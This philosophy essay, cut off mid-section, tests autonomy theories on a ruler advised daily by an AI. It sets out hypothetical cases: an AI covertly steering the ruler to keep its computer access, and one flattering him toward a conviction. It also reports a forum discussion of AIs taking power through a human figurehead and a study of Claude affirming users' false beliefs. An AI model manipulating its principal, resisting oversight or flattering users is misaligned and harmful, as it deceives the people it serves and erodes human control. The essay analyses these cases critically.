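# Autonomy theories and a ruler whose convictions an AI helped form

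## The ruler, the AI adviser and the meaning of autonomy

Personal autonomy means governing oneself by one's own desires, values and convictions. Philosophers have long disputed what makes a conviction one's own. People pick up most of their convictions from parents, teachers, newspapers and friends, so a conviction can come from outside and still belong to the person who holds it. Yet someone who acts on a creed he acquired through brainwashing does not seem to govern himself. Theories of autonomy are meant to explain this difference. Conversational AI presents a new kind of case for them, because a person may talk with such a system every day for years and change his mind on important matters along the way. If that person rules a country, the dispute also bears on who governs it.

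The ruler in this example is a head of government who came to office believing that a country should hold its elections on time, even in an emergency. For two years an AI system has advised him daily, summarising his intelligence reports, drafting his speeches and discussing policy with him late at night. Meanwhile violence has grown in two provinces. The ruler is now convinced that a vote this year would start a civil war and that elections must wait until the danger passes, so he signs a decree suspending them. Nobody threatened him or forged his signature, and the AI has no power to issue decrees.

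Whether the decision is his own seems to depend on what happened during the two years, and there are at least five possibilities.

1. Open argument. The AI presents true evidence and both sides of the question, including the best case for holding the vote. The ruler weighs it all and changes his mind.
2. Selected evidence. Everything the AI tells him is true, but the selection leads to one conclusion. He reads about elections that set off wars and never about elections that helped to end them. He does not know that there is a selection.
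3. Drift by flattery. The developers trained the AI to please its users. Each time the ruler leans towards delay, it praises his judgement and supplies another reason, and over the months the leaning hardens into a conviction. Nobody intends the result.
4. Covert steering. The AI has an aim of its own. Say that it seeks to keep its access to the state's computer systems, which the opposition has promised to cut off. It moves the ruler towards suspension in steps too small for him to notice.
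5. Requested change. The ruler already inclines to suspend the vote, but doubts keep him awake. He asks the AI to remove them, and it does.

By stipulation, he ends in the same state of mind in all five cases, and only the way he got there differs. He is wholeheartedly convinced, gives his cabinet the same reasons in the same words, and is glad to be a man who acts on this conviction. So if two of the cases deserve different verdicts, the reason cannot be what he thinks and feels about the decree as he signs it.

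This stipulation is artificial. A man who has heard the case for voting will usually know it better than a man who has not, and the ruler who asked to be rid of his doubts presumably remembers asking. The stipulation fixes only his present attitude to the conviction. His memories of the two years can still vary, and so can his reactions to things he has yet to learn, such as the logs of his own conversations or news that the violence has stopped. In some theories, autonomy depends mostly on those reactions.

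Suspending elections is a grave act, but the conviction behind it can be wrong and still be the ruler's own. People can govern themselves badly, and the ruler who heard both sides may still have reached a terrible conclusion. Natalie Stoljar, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, notes that many theorists expect a correct account of autonomy to distinguish self-rule from "right-rule".

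### Whose decision, and whose regime

Worries of this kind reached the news in the autumn of 2026. President Donald Trump had spent hours in the White House asking questions of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, according to a Time magazine report relayed by Euronews' *Did Trump order Maduro’s kidnapping based on Grok’s advice?* (2026). One question was how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. The original story, Eric Cortellessa's *What Trump Has Built* (2026), reported the exchange from an unnamed official who was present. Asking for a forecast like this is different from acquiring a new conviction about how to govern. Still, Democratic lawmakers demanded an explanation and warned that a privately controlled chatbot's answers could be inaccurate or manipulated, according to AFP's *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026). In *What Happens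 When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026) feared something closer to drift by flattery, in which AI will repeat leaders' own assumptions to them "with the authority of objective analysis".

In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, a Korean reporter asked the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2026) how anyone can tell whether a president who uses an AI assistant is still meaningfully in control or is simply endorsing a conclusion that a machine generated. The reporter treated endorsing a conclusion as the opposite of being in control, but some philosophers hold that a desire becomes a person's own when they endorse it on reflection. Bryson replied that there is no simple way to check for good use. She then moved straight from the president's mind to the institutions around him, saying that the more powerful a person is, the more it matters that a surrounding network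 holds that power to account.

Whether the ruler's decisions are his own is a separate question from whether his regime is human-controlled. "Human-controlled" may mean that a human decides, that the regime serves human aims, or that humans could change course.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), Sarah Buss and Andrea Westlund describe the puzzle of ownership with an analogy that closely fits the ruler. A political leader can hold office without having any real power to make decisions. Similarly, a person always has a certain authority over his own motives, since nobody else can make up his mind for him, but he may have no real power over them. Buss and Westlund write that every account of autonomy tries to explain what distinguishes the influences that undermine self-government from those that merely play a part in it.

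They also point out where the analogy fails. When an army dictates to a president which laws to approve, an observer can identify two decision-makers with separate points of view. Within one person's mind, there is no second party. Covert steering combines the two situations. There is a second party with its own aim, as with the army, but it influences the decree only through the ruler's sincere beliefs, so an observer would see only the ruler making up his mind.

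An exchange among people who study AI risk suggests that the question of control matters even when a human signs everything. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power over a state. In an online forum discussion of the subject, Lukas Finnveden, an analyst at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued that after such a coup succeeded, there would be much less risk of AI systems taking power for themselves. Part of his reasoning was that if AI systems capable of taking over a country did so on someone's instructions and then handed over the power, this would be evidence that they were serving that person faithfully.

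Another participant doubted this, arguing that AI systems that found it convenient to take over a country through humans might still find humans useful while they gathered more power. Finnveden conceded the possibility and said that it raised a problem of definition. The AIs might be practically guaranteed to come out on top eventually but, because it is convenient for international politics, rule for now through a human leader who believes he is in charge. It is unclear whether that counts as a takeover by a human or by the AIs.

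Finnveden thought the label made no practical difference for his purpose, which was to estimate how far a human takeover lowers the overall chance of an AI takeover. Relabelling an outcome does not change how likely it is. That seems right for forecasting. But other people need to know whether the human in a "human takeover" still makes the decisions or is merely a convenience for the AI. A neighbouring government needs this to know with whom it is signing a treaty, and citizens need it to decide whether to appeal to their leader.

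Finnveden's example also shows that whether a ruler's convictions are his own is a separate question from whether his regime is under human control. Finnveden stipulates who will win but nothing about the leader's convictions. The leader may have wanted power since childhood, and all his convictions may be his own, but it would still be doubtful that humans control his regime. Conversely, a ruler might hold a conviction that is in no good sense his own in a country whose courts and generals could still undo the decree within a week.

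### Autonomy about one conviction

John Christman's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes autonomy from freedom, though people treat them as the same thing in everyday speech. Freedom is the ability to act without constraints and, on some conceptions, with enough resources and power to make one's desires effective. Autonomy concerns whether the desires that move a person to act are independent and authentic. The ruler is about as free as anyone can be, and a dissident in one of his prisons has hardly any freedom, but her convictions may still be entirely her own.

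Policy documents on AI blur much the same line, because they use "human autonomy" to mean either authenticity or agency. Authenticity is internal and concerns whether a person's beliefs, values and motives are really his, rather than the product of manipulation or distortion. Agency is external and concerns whether he has real options and can make and carry out choices that matter to his life. The European Commission's expert group on AI was protecting authenticity when it wrote that AI systems should not unjustifiably deceive or manipulate people. The Asilomar Principles, a set of guidelines from 2017, protect agency with the principle that humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems. The ruler satisfies this principle in all five cases, since he has delegated nothing and signs every decree himself. If anything has gone wrong, the problem is with the authenticity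 of his convictions, and keeping the final decision in human hands will not reveal it.

Autonomy can also belong to a whole person or to one part of his life. Christman gives the example of an addicted smoker, who is autonomous in general but may be unable to control his smoking. Stoljar describes how theorists disagree about which of the two matters. Marina Oshana treats autonomy as a lasting condition of a person, who must have actual power and authority over the choices that direct her life. Others ask what makes a particular choice or preference autonomous at a particular time. Diana Meyers allows for both, distinguishing the ability to decide in particular situations from the ability to decide major matters such as whether to become a mother.

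The single conviction is a better unit for judging the ruler's autonomy than the whole person. Judged as a whole person, he would probably pass in all five cases, because he runs a government, argues with his ministers, and makes plans and keeps to them. But that verdict would not apply to the decree, which rests on one conviction that he did not hold two years ago. The AI may have left his views on taxation and his loyalty to his family unchanged. His conviction also depends on beliefs about the strength of the militias and the intentions of the opposition. An adviser could change the conviction by working only on those beliefs, so they have to be judged along with it. If two years of advice had changed most of what he thinks, the verdicts on single convictions would begin to add up to a verdict on him as a whole person.

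Christman distinguishes basic from ideal autonomy. A person has basic autonomy if he is responsible for what he does, independent and able to speak for himself. Ideal autonomy is the goal of being as authentic as a person can be, with desires shaped by neither manipulation nor self-distortion. Any plausible account of basic autonomy has to include most adults, while very few people, or none, may reach the ideal. Neither standard settles much about the ruler, because he has basic autonomy in every case and would fall short of the ideal even if he had never consulted an AI, as would any politician with a party and a speechwriter. A useful test has to fall between the two, strict enough to have some chance of distinguishing covert steering from open argument, but loose enough that taking advice does not by itself disqualify a conviction.

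The distinction also matters politically, because basic autonomy protects a person from having others decide for him for his own good. If every influenced ruler lost that status, any rival with a theory about a ruler's adviser would have a pretext for deposing him. Finding that one conviction is not the ruler's own gives no such pretext, because he is still a responsible adult who can answer for himself, though he may be wrong about where that belief came from.

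Philosophers usually divide the requirements of autonomy into two sets. Competency conditions are the abilities a person needs, such as rational thought, self-control and freedom from systematic self-deception. Authenticity conditions specify when a desire or conviction is the person's own. Most of the dispute about the ruler concerns authenticity, because he can clearly reason and control himself. But the two sets are not entirely separate. Two years of praise might weaken a man's ability to notice that he is fooling himself, in which case drift by flattery would damage a competency in the process of producing a conviction.

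### Four families of account

Endorsement accounts, the best known of which is Harry Frankfurt's, hold that a desire is a person's own if, on reflection, they want to be moved by it. Historical accounts hold that whether a conviction is a person's own depends on how it was formed. Reasons-responsive accounts hold that autonomy is the ability to recognise reasons and act on them. Relational accounts hold that autonomy depends on, or partly consists in, a person's relations with others.

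Buss and Westlund also discuss incompatibilism, the view that people do not govern themselves if events beyond their control fully determine their motives. It is a serious position in the debate about free will, but it gives no way to distinguish the five cases. If such events determine the ruler's conviction when an AI secretly steers him, they presumably determine it just as fully when he listens to both sides and changes his mind.

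## Endorsement: does the ruler want to have these convictions?

Frankfurt's account of ownership began as a theory of free will. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), he asked how persons differ from other creatures that want things. He answered that persons also care about which of their desires move them to act. Gary Watson reprinted the essay in *Free Will* (1982), next to a rival account of his own.

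### Desires about desires

A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as eat or suspend an election. People usually have several at once, and some of them conflict. Frankfurt uses the word "will" for the one a person acts on. A man on a diet may intend to refuse the cake, but if his desire to eat it is stronger, that desire is his will.

A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he could help them more if he knew what their craving was like. The doctor wants to want the drug. But he does not want to act on the craving, and he may have no desire to take the drug. A second-order volition goes further, because the person wants a particular first-order desire to be his will, meaning the desire that moves him to act. For example, someone who wants to be moved by a desire to concentrate on his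 work must already have some desire to concentrate.

Frankfurt calls a creature without second-order volitions a wanton. Animals and very young children are wantons, and perhaps some adults are too. A wanton may be clever at getting what he wants, but he has no preference about which of his desires he acts on.

Frankfurt illustrates the difference with three drug addicts who have the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his craving and always loses his struggle against it. He has sided with his desire to abstain, so it makes sense for him to say that the force moving him is not his own. The wanton addict takes the drug without caring which desire moves him. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would renew the craving if it began to fade. His will is not free, because the craving would move him whether he wanted it to or not. But Frankfurt thinks he takes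 the drug of his own free will and may be morally responsible for taking it, because he has made the craving his own by wanting it to move him.

The ruler also meets Frankfurt's condition. He wants to suspend the vote, and he wants this desire to move him, since he is glad to be a man who acts on his conviction. But his conviction also includes the factual belief that a vote would start a civil war, and a person does not make a factual belief his own by wanting to have it. If anything, wanting to believe something is a reason to distrust the belief. Frankfurt's account therefore covers the desire that moves the ruler to sign, but offers little help with his beliefs about militias and voters.

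Frankfurt revised the account several times. Second-order desires can conflict too, and a person who cannot settle such a conflict may have no second-order volition at all. So Frankfurt came to require wholeheartedness, meaning that the person is not divided about where he stands. A wholehearted ruler can still feel regret about the elections, as long as he has no doubt about which side he is on. Frankfurt later explained wholeheartedness in terms of satisfaction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describe as an absence of restlessness or resistance when a motive moves a person. A satisfied person has no inclination to change his motive, and he does not need an extra thought approving of it.

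### Values and procedural independence

Watson agrees that people sometimes act on desires that are not fully theirs, but he explains this by distinguishing wanting from valuing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face without seeing anything good in it. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends he would say define a good and defensible life, if he were calm and not deceiving himself. He judges what to do from these values and his beliefs about the facts. He acts freely when his values move him, but not when a craving or compulsion moves him against them.

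Watson thinks this is also closer to how people decide. They usually ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, and seldom which of their desires they want to act on. When the ruler considers the decree, he thinks about the two provinces and hardly at all about his own motives. If he concludes that suspending the vote is best, he will also want his desire to suspend it to be effective, but that second-order volition results from his judgement.

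The ruler also passes Watson's test, because the decree follows from what he sincerely judges to be best. But an adviser can change that judgement without changing his values. Suppose the ruler has always valued peace above procedure. An AI can give him selected evidence that raises his estimate of the chance of war, and his unchanged values then lead him to the decree.

Watson describes one way a person can mistake a desire for a value. A strong desire or a few drinks may temporarily sway someone's judgement, which he later regrets. Watson could say that the decree did not express the ruler's values if the ruler favoured it only late at night, while the AI was praising him, but he still favours it the next morning in front of his cabinet.

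Gerald Dworkin, another early defender of an endorsement account, added a condition called procedural independence. Even if a person identifies with his motives, he lacks autonomy if others have influenced him so decisively that "we are not prepared to think of it as his own choice" (Dworkin, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The ruler's approval therefore counts only if it came about in an acceptable way. Open argument presumably meets this condition, and covert steering presumably fails it. But Dworkin's wording gives little help with cases where the AI selects the evidence or its flattery makes the ruler's views drift, because people who disagree about those cases disagree about whether to think of the conviction as the ruler's own choice. A usable version of the condition would have to list the forbidden kinds of influence.

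Dworkin later put less weight on approval. By 1988 he held that an autonomous person need not identify with his motives, as long as he can change his preferences through uncoerced reflection and act on them. On this view, the ruler's wholehearted support for the decree matters less than whether he could still change his mind.

### One verdict for five cases

Without a condition like Dworkin's, an endorsement account is purely structural, meaning that ownership depends only on how a person's attitudes fit together when he acts. By stipulation, the ruler has the same attitudes to his conviction in all five cases, and he endorses it wholeheartedly. So a purely structural account must count the decision as his in all five.

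That verdict is easy to accept if the AI argued openly, but hard to accept if it steered the ruler covertly. It also has an odd result when the ruler asks to be changed. While he lies awake, he is divided, and on Frankfurt's later view a divided person has not yet made either side fully his own. He asks the AI to end the division, and once it does, he feels no restlessness, so the conviction counts as his. On Frankfurt's account, it does not matter whether he found an answer to his doubts or the AI talked him out of having them.

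Frankfurt accepts that how a person came to have his attitudes makes no difference. He had already written in the 1971 essay that someone else might be responsible, even morally responsible, for a person's will being free. In a footnote, he supposes that another person has deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict, and says that both may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, though neither is solely responsible. He compares them to two people who flick two switches at the same moment, when either switch would have turned on the light. If an AI can be responsible for anything, covert steering might have the same structure, with the ruler and the AI each fully responsible for the decree.

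Frankfurt defended this position at more length in "Three Concepts of Free Action" (1975), where he discusses a devil or neurologist who can control another person's mind. If the controller intervenes continuously, so that each of the subject's mental states comes from a separate act of interference, the subject is like a marionette. He has no character of his own, and Frankfurt denies that he is a person at all. But if the controller gives the subject a stable character and then leaves him alone, the subject responds to the world out of that character. He can identify with some of his desires, as anyone else can, and in doing so he takes responsibility for them and for what they lead him to do.

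Covert steering falls between these two. The AI intervenes for two years, but only on one subject, and it leaves the rest of the ruler's character intact. If he would keep his conviction after the AI stopped intervening, he resembles the subject with a stable character, and Frankfurt would hold him responsible. The answer is less clear if the AI has to adjust him every evening to keep the conviction from fading. Even then he is not a marionette, because he still has his other convictions and can judge the new one by them.

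Frankfurt's main reason for dismissing origins is that nobody creates his own character. *Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr 2018) quotes a later reply to the philosopher John Martin Fischer, in which Frankfurt says that circumstances beyond our control inevitably shape and sustain us, and that it is irrelevant whether the causes are natural forces or a manipulator's designs. In a passage that appears in the blog post *Toward Post Cartesian Theology Part 4* (2007), Frankfurt says that a person becomes responsible for his character by taking responsibility for it, which he does when he identifies with some of his attitudes, whether or not he caused himself to have them.

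Most of these arguments concern moral responsibility, and on that subject Frankfurt's conclusion is plausible. The families of people killed by the militias or arrested by the army may reasonably blame a ruler who signed the decree gladly, whatever his adviser did. But the neighbouring government about to sign a treaty wants to know what will determine his next decision, and knowing that he would deserve the blame for it does not help.

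The verdict has the same limit when applied to the regime. It means that a human decides in all five cases. But under covert steering, the decree still serves the AI's aim even if the ruler sincerely approves of it, and his approval does not show whether anyone could reverse the decree.

### Higher and higher desires

The oldest objection to Frankfurt's account is that it leads to an infinite regress. If a second-order volition makes a first-order desire the ruler's own, something must explain why the second-order volition is his own. A third-order desire might do so, but it would need a fourth-order desire to make it his own, and so on. Stopping at the second level looks arbitrary.

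Watson objects by asking why someone could not be a wanton about his second-order desires. A person may have several of them and not care which one wins. Second-order desires are still only desires, so bringing them into a conflict adds more competing desires without giving any of them special authority.

Frankfurt had foreseen the regress, and he first replied that a person can end it by committing himself decisively. If someone wants without reservation to be moved by the desire to work, his commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels, so he can properly say that no question arises about whether he wants to want this. Watson objected that if a decisive commitment just means refusing to go any higher, the refusal is arbitrary. If commitment is instead what explains endorsement, then the theory is about commitment, and people can commit themselves directly to a course of action without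 needing desires about desires.

In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), Frankfurt tried to show that a person's decision to stop questioning his desires need not be arbitrary. Someone who has checked a sum and is confident of the answer has a good reason to stop checking, even though he could check again. Likewise, a person may stop questioning what he wants because he is confident that further reflection would not change his mind.

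The comparison with checking a sum works well for open argument, where the ruler has tested his conviction against the best case for holding the vote. It works badly for drift by flattery, because the ruler is checking his leaning with an adviser that agrees with whatever he leans towards. Each check makes him more confident, whether or not he is right. Frankfurt does not require the confidence to be well founded, and if he did, his account would no longer be purely structural.

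Satisfaction is a better answer to the regress. It is only an absence of restlessness, so no further attitude has to support it. But a condition this simple is easier for someone else to bring about than a more demanding one. Many things can make a person stop feeling restless, including exhaustion, a sedative or an adviser that removes doubts on request.

### Endorsement that someone else has shaped

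Irving Thalberg and Marilyn Friedman raised a different objection, which Christman reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Manipulation or oppression can distort a person's reflective judgements about himself as thoroughly as his everyday desires. A woman whose upbringing taught her that she exists to serve her husband may want to obey him and also approve of wanting to. Any doubt her upbringing casts on her obedience applies equally to her approval. Critics also point out that when people reflect, they often merely rationalise what they already want.

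*It's Easy Being Free*, a paper on accounts like Frankfurt's, describes how this can happen without any manipulator. Someone whose desires conflict with her second-order volitions can either change the desires or revise her view of which desires she wants to have. Both produce the harmony that Frankfurt requires, and there is evidence that people revise their conceptions of themselves quite readily to escape such conflicts. If that harmony is enough for free will, free will seems too easy to get.

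Thalberg and Friedman's objection is especially serious for the ruler because his adviser helps to shape his picture of himself. When he took office, he presumably thought of himself as a leader who would insist on holding elections on time. If the AI had given him only a strong urge to delay the vote, the urge would have clashed with the kind of leader he wanted to be, and he would have resisted it, as the unwilling addict resists his craving. The urge would then have qualified as interference on Frankfurt's account, because the ruler would have experienced it as a force that was not his own.

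But the AI also drafts his speeches and talks with him late at night. Over many small remarks, it can describe him as a man who puts lives before procedure and has the courage to be unpopular. Once he has accepted this description, his desire to suspend the vote no longer clashes with anything and looks like an expression of his character. The AI has changed the standard by which he judges his desires, so on reflection he now approves of what he would once have rejected. If it had changed only his desires, he would be divided, but because it changed his self-image too, he is wholehearted. On a purely structural account, then, the more thorough manipulation produces the conviction that is more fully his own.

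Replacing higher-order desires with values does not help. In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson objects that Frankfurt's distinctions cannot deal with questions about where second-order attitudes come from. The citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions from birth to like their lives, might well have effective second-order volitions. Watson suggests that brainwashing needs a different treatment from compulsion, and he admits in a footnote that his objection to Frankfurt also applies to his own account, which is based on values.

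Many philosophers have responded by adding conditions on the reflection, such as that it be undistorted or have an acceptable causal history. These conditions can distinguish covert steering from open argument, but adding them means giving up the claim that the present structure of a person's attitudes is enough for autonomy.

Cyr instead defends Frankfurt's claim against a well-known case from Alfred Mele, in which psychologists implant a killer's values in a kind woman overnight. Cyr replies that even she may act freely. He argues that anyone who ever acts freely must do so for a first time, in childhood, from a character over which they had no control. If acting freely required earlier control over one's character, that control would also have to be exercised freely, which would require still earlier control, and so on back past the person's birth. So either nobody acts freely, or people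 can act freely from characters they did not choose.

Cyr draws on a short story by Greg Egan that comes close to a case of requested change. Its narrator, Mark, has a brain implant modelled on the neural records of four thousand dead men, and software that lets him set his own tastes. He decides to be attracted to a woman, Julia, and falls in love with her. At first he worries that he did not really choose her. Later he reflects that his parents and millions of ancestors are in his head as well, so four thousand more people make little difference.

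Cyr's argument shows that a conviction can be a person's own even if he did not control what produced it, but not that every way of producing a conviction is equally good. A child has no settled outlook for his upbringing to replace, but the ruler had one, and in covert steering the AI bypassed it. Cyr allows that manipulation reduces a person's freedom, because someone who has had less control over what he is like has less control over what he does. So on Cyr's view the ruler could meet the threshold in all five cases and still be less free under covert steering than under open argument. That difference in degree would come from how his convictions were formed, which is not part of the threshold.

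### Approval in real conversations

If an adviser can lead a person to endorse a conviction, that endorsement may be weak evidence that the conviction is his own. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide some data on this in *Who's in Charge?*, which analyses 1.5 million conversations between consumers and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from one week in December 2025. They count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that his beliefs about reality are inaccurate, his value judgements do not reflect his own values, or his actions do not fit those values.

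A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or in which a user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. One Claude model removed barely relevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a validation test, more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's. No researcher read users' conversations without permission.

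Anthropic reports in its summary of the study that about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Mild potential was much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software and about 3% of those about law and government, the category closest to the ruler's work.

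When Claude risked distorting users' beliefs, it was most often by agreeing too readily with what they already thought, and seldom by inventing facts. Users typically looked for confirmation, received it and built further claims on it, so most of these conversations escalated. In one group of severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were prophets or had a divine mission, and they developed ever more elaborate pictures of who they were. This is an extreme form of the influence on self-image that makes the ruler's endorsement suspect. It also resembles drift by flattery, since nobody needed to intend the result.

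Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than average. In some of these conversations, the user seemed to have actually been disempowered, for instance because they reported sending a message that Claude had drafted. When the signs pointed to distorted actions or value judgements, the share of positive ratings was well below average. Some users who had sent such messages to partners or relatives wrote that "it wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their own intuition. But when users had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them, the share of positive ratings stayed above average.

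These figures compare different conversations rather than following the same people from approval to regret, and people who click a rating button may not be typical users. The low ratings for distorted actions are partly a product of the method, because the researchers used expressions of regret to help identify those cases. The high ratings for false beliefs are more informative, because the users had acted on those beliefs, in some cases by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators, and most still expressed belief rather than regret.

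A defender of Frankfurt could answer that a thumbs up shows only that a user liked a conversation, perhaps after a few seconds' thought. It doesn't show which motives he wants to act on, so it is not a second-order volition. Sharma and colleagues also assume that people have deeper values which they must discover for themselves, and which their judgements can fail to express. Frankfurt holds that a person makes a motive his own partly by identifying with it, so he could reject some of the study's verdicts about authenticity. The study therefore cannot refute his theory of what ownership is, but it does suggest that an observer should not treat expressed approval as good evidence of ownership, particularly when the approval rests on factual beliefs that the same adviser has confirmed, such as the ruler's belief in a coming civil war.

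The researchers studied ordinary users and examined each conversation separately, so they could not have seen a change that took two years. A head of government has ministers and intelligence agencies to contradict his adviser, though they may also tell him what he wants to hear. He will probably find it harder than an ordinary user to learn from the results of his actions. Someone who sends a disastrous message to a partner may know by the evening that it was a mistake. If the ruler suspends the vote and no civil war follows, he will probably conclude that the decree prevented one.

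## Learning the history: would the ruler still accept the conviction?

The ruler endorses his conviction but does not know how he came to hold it. One way to repair an endorsement account is to ask whether he would still accept the conviction if he found out. John Christman has defended a test of this kind since 1991, and has since changed it in a way that matters a good deal for the ruler.

### Two versions of the test

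Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) set out the first version, whose conditions Mele quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993). A person is autonomous relative to a desire if he paid attention to its development and did not resist it, or would not have resisted had he paid attention. The lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. Minimal rationality requires only that a person's beliefs contain no glaring contradictions and that his preferences be transitive, so that someone who prefers peace to order and order to liberty also prefers peace to liberty. Christman does not require objectively good reasons for the desire, because he thinks that would cut autonomy off from the judgements real people make.

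When the AI argued openly, the ruler followed the process and did not resist it. When the AI steered him covertly, he would presumably have resisted if he had noticed in the first months what the AI was trying to do. The resistance that counts here is the ruler's during the change, when he still more or less believed in holding elections on time.

This version has trouble with ordinary upbringings. A woman may think her parents were far too strict, and she might have fought them if she had understood what they were doing, yet she may be quite content with the disciplined person she became. On the 1991 test, it is doubtful that her discipline is autonomous. Christman avoids this result in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* by arguing that what matters is how a person relates to a trait given its history, and that she may dislike the history while accepting the trait.

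His book *The Politics of Persons* (2009) contains the full later version, which Quante reproduces in *Autonomous by default* (2012). This version applies to a person's "basic organizing values and commitments" and has five conditions.

1. The person is competent to form effective intentions on the basis of the value, with the social, bodily, emotional and cognitive skills this takes.
2. He has a general capacity to reflect critically on the value and on his other basic motives.
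3. He is to imagine reflecting on it at length, in a variety of conditions, in the light of an adequate description of the historical processes behind it.
4. After that reflection he would not be alienated from it. He would not feel and judge that it has no place in an acceptable story of his life, as organised by his "diachronic practical identity", meaning his practical sense of who he is over time.
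5. No distorting factors constrain the imagined reflection.

The first two are competency conditions, and the other three make up the authenticity condition. The third condition concerns what would happen if the ruler reflected, so strictly he need not do any imagining himself, and someone else can try to work out the result.

Someone alienated from a desire does more than disapprove of it. He has negative feelings about it, and it moves him only weakly or against inner conflict. It feels like an outside force constricting him, and he wants to reject it, change it and resist its effects. Christman's example is a revolutionary who discovers that she is devoted to the cause only because her kidnappers once tortured her, a memory she had suppressed. If learning this would make her disavow her devotion, her autonomy was already in question before she learned it.

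"Adequate" applies to both the description of the history and the reflection on it. Christman's fifth condition deals with the reflection. How much detail the description needs is less clear, but presumably it must include whatever would affect the person's reaction. "He talked with an adviser for two years" is true in all five of the ruler's cases, but it is too vague to be an adequate description of any of them.

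Non-alienation requires less than Frankfurt's wholeheartedness. Christman thinks that everyone has some inner conflict and that ironic acceptance of it may even be healthy. Schnieder (2012) explains in *Die Funktion der Non-Alienation-Bedingung in John Christmans Autonomiekonzeption* that Christman wants a standard that ordinary people with very different ways of life can meet.

Quante objects that the new condition is as ambiguous as the one it replaced. Christman does not say where autonomy ends in the wide range between wholehearted approval and a revulsion so deep that a person can no longer function. The ruler's reaction could easily fall in that range. He might learn the history, feel uneasy, wish he had come to his view some other way, and still govern by it. If only deep alienation rules out autonomy, as Quante thinks the most charitable reading requires, the conviction is still his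 own.

### Influences that have to stay hidden

Work on adaptive preferences offers another way to judge a conviction's history. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster describes these as preferences that people form unconsciously in response to what they believe they cannot have. His example is the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes, decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. Elster thought that adaptive preferences lack autonomy, but he had no definition of autonomy that satisfied him. He treated it as whatever is left after removing the desires that faulty mechanisms have produced. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (2011), Colburn points out that this is circular, since one needs some idea of autonomy to explain why the mechanisms are faulty.

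Elster also had to distinguish the fox from someone who practises what he called character planning. A man who knows he will never be a concert pianist may deliberately cultivate an interest in teaching. Like the fox, he fits his wants to his options, but Elster saw nothing wrong with this. The fact that the fox's change is unconscious isn't enough to explain the difference, because hunger and tiredness also arise unconsciously, and hardly anyone thinks that wanting dinner threatens autonomy.

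Colburn bases his solution on a definition of autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. A person decides for himself if he would endorse the value on reflection and that reflection is independent. Covert influence destroys this independence. An influence is covert when the explanation of someone's commitment would stop being the explanation if he knew about it.

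He borrows an example from Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single frames of an ice-cream advertisement during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice, and in the interval people want ice cream. They think they want it because it is delicious. If they learn about the frames, some will find other reasons for wanting ice cream, and others will experience the desire as an unwelcome craving. In both groups, the frames alone no longer explain a sincerely held preference. By contrast, a man may not realise that he loves the harp because his grandmother played it. He could learn this and still love the harp for the same reason, so the explanation did not have to be hidden from him.

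Covert steering fits the definition well. If the AI had told the ruler to suspend the vote so that it could keep its access to the state's computers, he would have rejected the idea or called the technicians. Open argument doesn't fit, because nothing in it had to stay hidden. Colburn's test and Christman's usually give the same result in these two cases, but they can give different results in the two cases in between.

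In the selected-evidence case, Colburn's verdict depends on whether the selection had to be secret to work. Readers of a party newspaper often know that the editors choose stories to suit the party, and the stories persuade them anyway. If the ruler would have been just as easy to persuade had he known about the selection, it was hidden but not covert, and his conviction passes Colburn's test. But he might still be furious to learn that his adviser had done this secretly, and so disgusted with the conviction that he wants to be rid of it, in which case it fails Christman's later test.

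Had the ruler known of the selection in the first year, he would probably have asked for the other reports. The selection was covert because it worked only because he did not know about it. By the end of the second year, though, the conviction has probably become part of how he sees himself, and when he learns about the selection he is annoyed for an afternoon and carries on. Colburn would say that the ruler did not decide for himself when he signed the decree, even if he has since found independent reasons for it. On Christman's 2009 test, the conviction was already his when he signed, because he would have accepted it had he known.

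Flattery is harder to classify, because praise can work in more than one way. It may only embolden the ruler to act on a judgement he has already reached from the evidence, and it can do that even if he knows it is having this effect. But praise can also take the place of evidence, so that he believes a war is coming mainly because it is pleasant to hear that he is right. He could not go on believing it while thinking that this was his only ground, just as the fox can't go on believing the grapes are sour while knowing that he believes it only because he can't reach them. Under Colburn's test, the influence is covert to the extent that praise worked in this second way, even though nobody intended the result, just as nobody tricked the fox.

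Christman's later test is probably easier for the flattered ruler to pass. He had the leaning before the AI praised it, so the conviction fits easily into the story of his life. People also tend to forgive an influence that confirmed what they already believed.

### The ruler reads the record

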